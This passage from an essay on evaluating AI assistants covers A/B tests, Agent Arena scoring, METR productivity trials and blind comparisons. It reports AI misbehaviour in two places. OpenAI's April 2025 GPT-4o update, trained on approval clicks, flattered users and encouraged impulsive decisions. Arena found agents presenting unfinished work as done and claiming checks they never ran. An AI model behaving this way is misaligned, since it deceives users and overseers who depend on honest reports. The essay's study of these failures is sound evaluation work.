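Judging assistants by long use also has problems. People learn to write prompts that suit the assistant they already have, and they know which one they are using. A user who switches after six months may be comparing an assistant they know well with one they are still learning to use.

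### Tests on live products

Companies can learn from normal use by running an A/B test. They give a new version to randomly chosen users while the rest keep the old one, then compare what the two groups do. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups should come from the change. The test also covers the whole system, including the harness and the servers.

Deciding what to measure is difficult. Products record ratings, repeated requests, downloads and abandoned sessions, but each has several possible explanations. A user may stop writing because the job is done or because they have given up. An average can also rise while some users are worse off. If an update raises approval from 80% to 82% among 98% of users but cuts it to 40% among the other 2%, average approval still rises to about 81%.

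Arena applies the same idea to agents in public. In Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, chance decides which model handles a session, and software looks for signs of success in the record. As Arena first described the method, these included users' approve and disapprove buttons, praise and complaints in their messages, how well the agent responded to corrections, and its errors with tools. For each sign, the effect of a model is

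effect = average outcome with this model − average outcome over all models

Choosing the right signs was hard. The original score for responding to corrections counted only what happened after a user had objected. Suppose one agent makes two mistakes in 100 turns and repairs one, while another makes 40 and repairs 32. The first would score 50% and the second 80%, although the first leaves only one mistake unrepaired and the second leaves eight. In September 2026, Arena changed the score so that getting things right the first time also counts. A score for command-line errors had a similar flaw, which Arena fixed in October.

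The table shows selected results from Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November and based on about a million sessions. The scores combine several signs of success, so the formula for win rates doesn't apply to them directly.

| Model and effort | Overall index | Task completion | Median cost per task | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 | 1 hour |
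| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 | 26 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 1,313 | 1,277 | $5.53 | 19 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1,291 | 1,293 | $2.17 | 17 minutes |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the overall index by 107 points, but on task completion it is slightly behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, which costs a quarter as much. So the models look far apart only when the measure covers how the work went as well as whether the job got done.

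Signals from users can't reveal failures that users don't see. Arena found that agents occasionally present incomplete work as finished. In a separate comparison of 27 models over 90,000 sessions, it found agents that claimed to have run checks they never ran. A user who believes such a claim may well click "approve".

Privacy limits what companies can learn in this way, as Anthropic found when it investigated the 2025 faults. Totals and averages reveal less about individuals, but they show only that something changed, and engineers often need to read the conversation to find out why. Arenas can ask for consent, and Kovuru and Jannu's design checks that a user has agreed to publication before it accepts a task. People who agree to publication are unlikely to submit their payroll or a medical letter, so the votes will provide little evidence about such work.

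### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

A company can run all of these tests and still release a worse product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

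OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The new score and the update's other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

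Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, a step it informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them said its behaviour felt slightly off.

None of these testers explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's release checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. The company had to weigh good metrics against the testers' vague unease, and it decided to go ahead with the release based on the metrics.

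The company then watched early use and feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April it was clear something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was a weaker check than it appeared because the model had been trained partly on clicks of approval buttons, which were also among the test's measures. A model trained to earn approval will probably earn it in a test, whether or not it has become more useful. A measure not used in training, such as whether people later regretted following the advice, would have been more independent.

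Immediate approval is a particularly poor guide to an answer's quality when someone asks for an opinion. A person who shows ChatGPT a weak business plan may enjoy its praise, click the thumbs-up and discover the weakness months later. OpenAI said in its first statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

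Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust the evaluations and the A/B test over the testers. The testers had noticed a real problem. They had spent a long time with the model and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave, while a typical user in the A/B test was getting help with a task. But OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well, so this one case doesn't show how reliable their unease is. Some ordinary users also noticed the problem, and their feedback helped lead OpenAI to withdraw the update.

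OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned a trial phase in which volunteers would give direct feedback. Volunteers can describe what bothers them, which users can't do with a thumbs-down, but they may be more enthusiastic or more expert than most users.

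### Timing people at work

A controlled trial can test whether an assistant helps people at work. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who worked on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid the use of AI.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had expected tasks to take 24% less time with AI, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

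Such a mistake is easy to make because each developer did a task only one way and had to guess how long it would have taken the other way. The trial measured only time, so the developers may have been right about other things, such as the work being less tiring.

METR measured the slowdown with tools from early 2025 and no longer treats it as current. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on a total of more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

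METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because developers who valued AI most avoided the trial. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it. Other developers ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

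METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than measured, and that developers in early 2026 were likely faster with AI than a year before. Some of this selection also affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and says newer models needed much less guidance.

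People's own estimates remain much higher. In a survey METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which means taking 67% less time. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier mistake. The survey covered different people and newer tools, so the gap between its estimates and the trial results doesn't measure how wrong the respondents were.

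These trials compare AI with no AI, while a buyer usually wants to compare two assistants. That comparison should be easier for someone who has just used both, because they don't have to imagine the alternative. But the difference between two good assistants is probably smaller than the difference between having one and not, and the developers got even the direction of that larger difference wrong.

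### Telling models apart

Arena votes show that people can notice differences between models without seeing the models' names. In the data-analysis arena, Claude Opus 5 won 88.5% of its contests, which would be practically impossible if users couldn't tell its work from other models'. Votes are harder to interpret when models have close ratings, because an even split can mean that voters see no difference or that they see one but disagree about which model is better.

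A triangle test, which food companies use, can distinguish these cases. A person sees three answers to the same request, two from one model and one from another, and picks the odd one out. Someone who can't tell the models apart will be right a third of the time, or about ten times in 30 trials, so 15 or more correct answers would be good evidence that the person can tell them apart. The person doesn't have to say which model is better, so differences in taste don't affect the result.

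Models differ enough for software to recognise them. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a program that identifies a model from its one-word answers. The program correctly identified all ten models in a test that hid their names and used more than 90 questions for each. With only the 20 best questions, it identified eight. Users may not be able to do the same, since the program compares answers with stored profiles of many models, which no user does. Still, the result makes it less surprising when a regular user says that an assistant feels different after an unannounced model change.

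### When a user's report is good evidence

Blinding matters most when the difference is small or the user has a favourite. Suppose a colleague hides the assistants' names and gives a user ten pairs of results in random order. A user with no real preference would pick the same assistant nine or ten times in only about 2% of such tests. Blinding removes the influence of a company's reputation but not of style, which is part of the answer itself.

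Repeated use reveals rare faults and inconsistency, but when two products look different, it is hard to keep users from knowing which one they are using for weeks. A company can hide which model is in use by giving both the same interface, as in an A/B test. An individual can compare saved results from several weeks with the assistants' names removed, but this leaves out waiting times and how each assistant responded to corrections.

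When users report a difference in speed or correctness, it helps to check an outcome. They can time their work, run the code or compare an expense report with the receipts. They shouldn't rely on memory, because developers in METR's trial misjudged how AI had affected their speed. For clarity or tone, the user's judgment is what should be measured. Someone who consistently finds one assistant's answers easier to read in blind tests can't really be wrong about that, although another user may find the opposite.

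Agreement between users adds less than it seems to if they have influenced each other. If n people's errors have an average correlation r, their reports carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 reports are worth about nine. People who complain in the same forum thread have read each other's posts, while people who report the same symptom separately, before any news of it, provide much better evidence.
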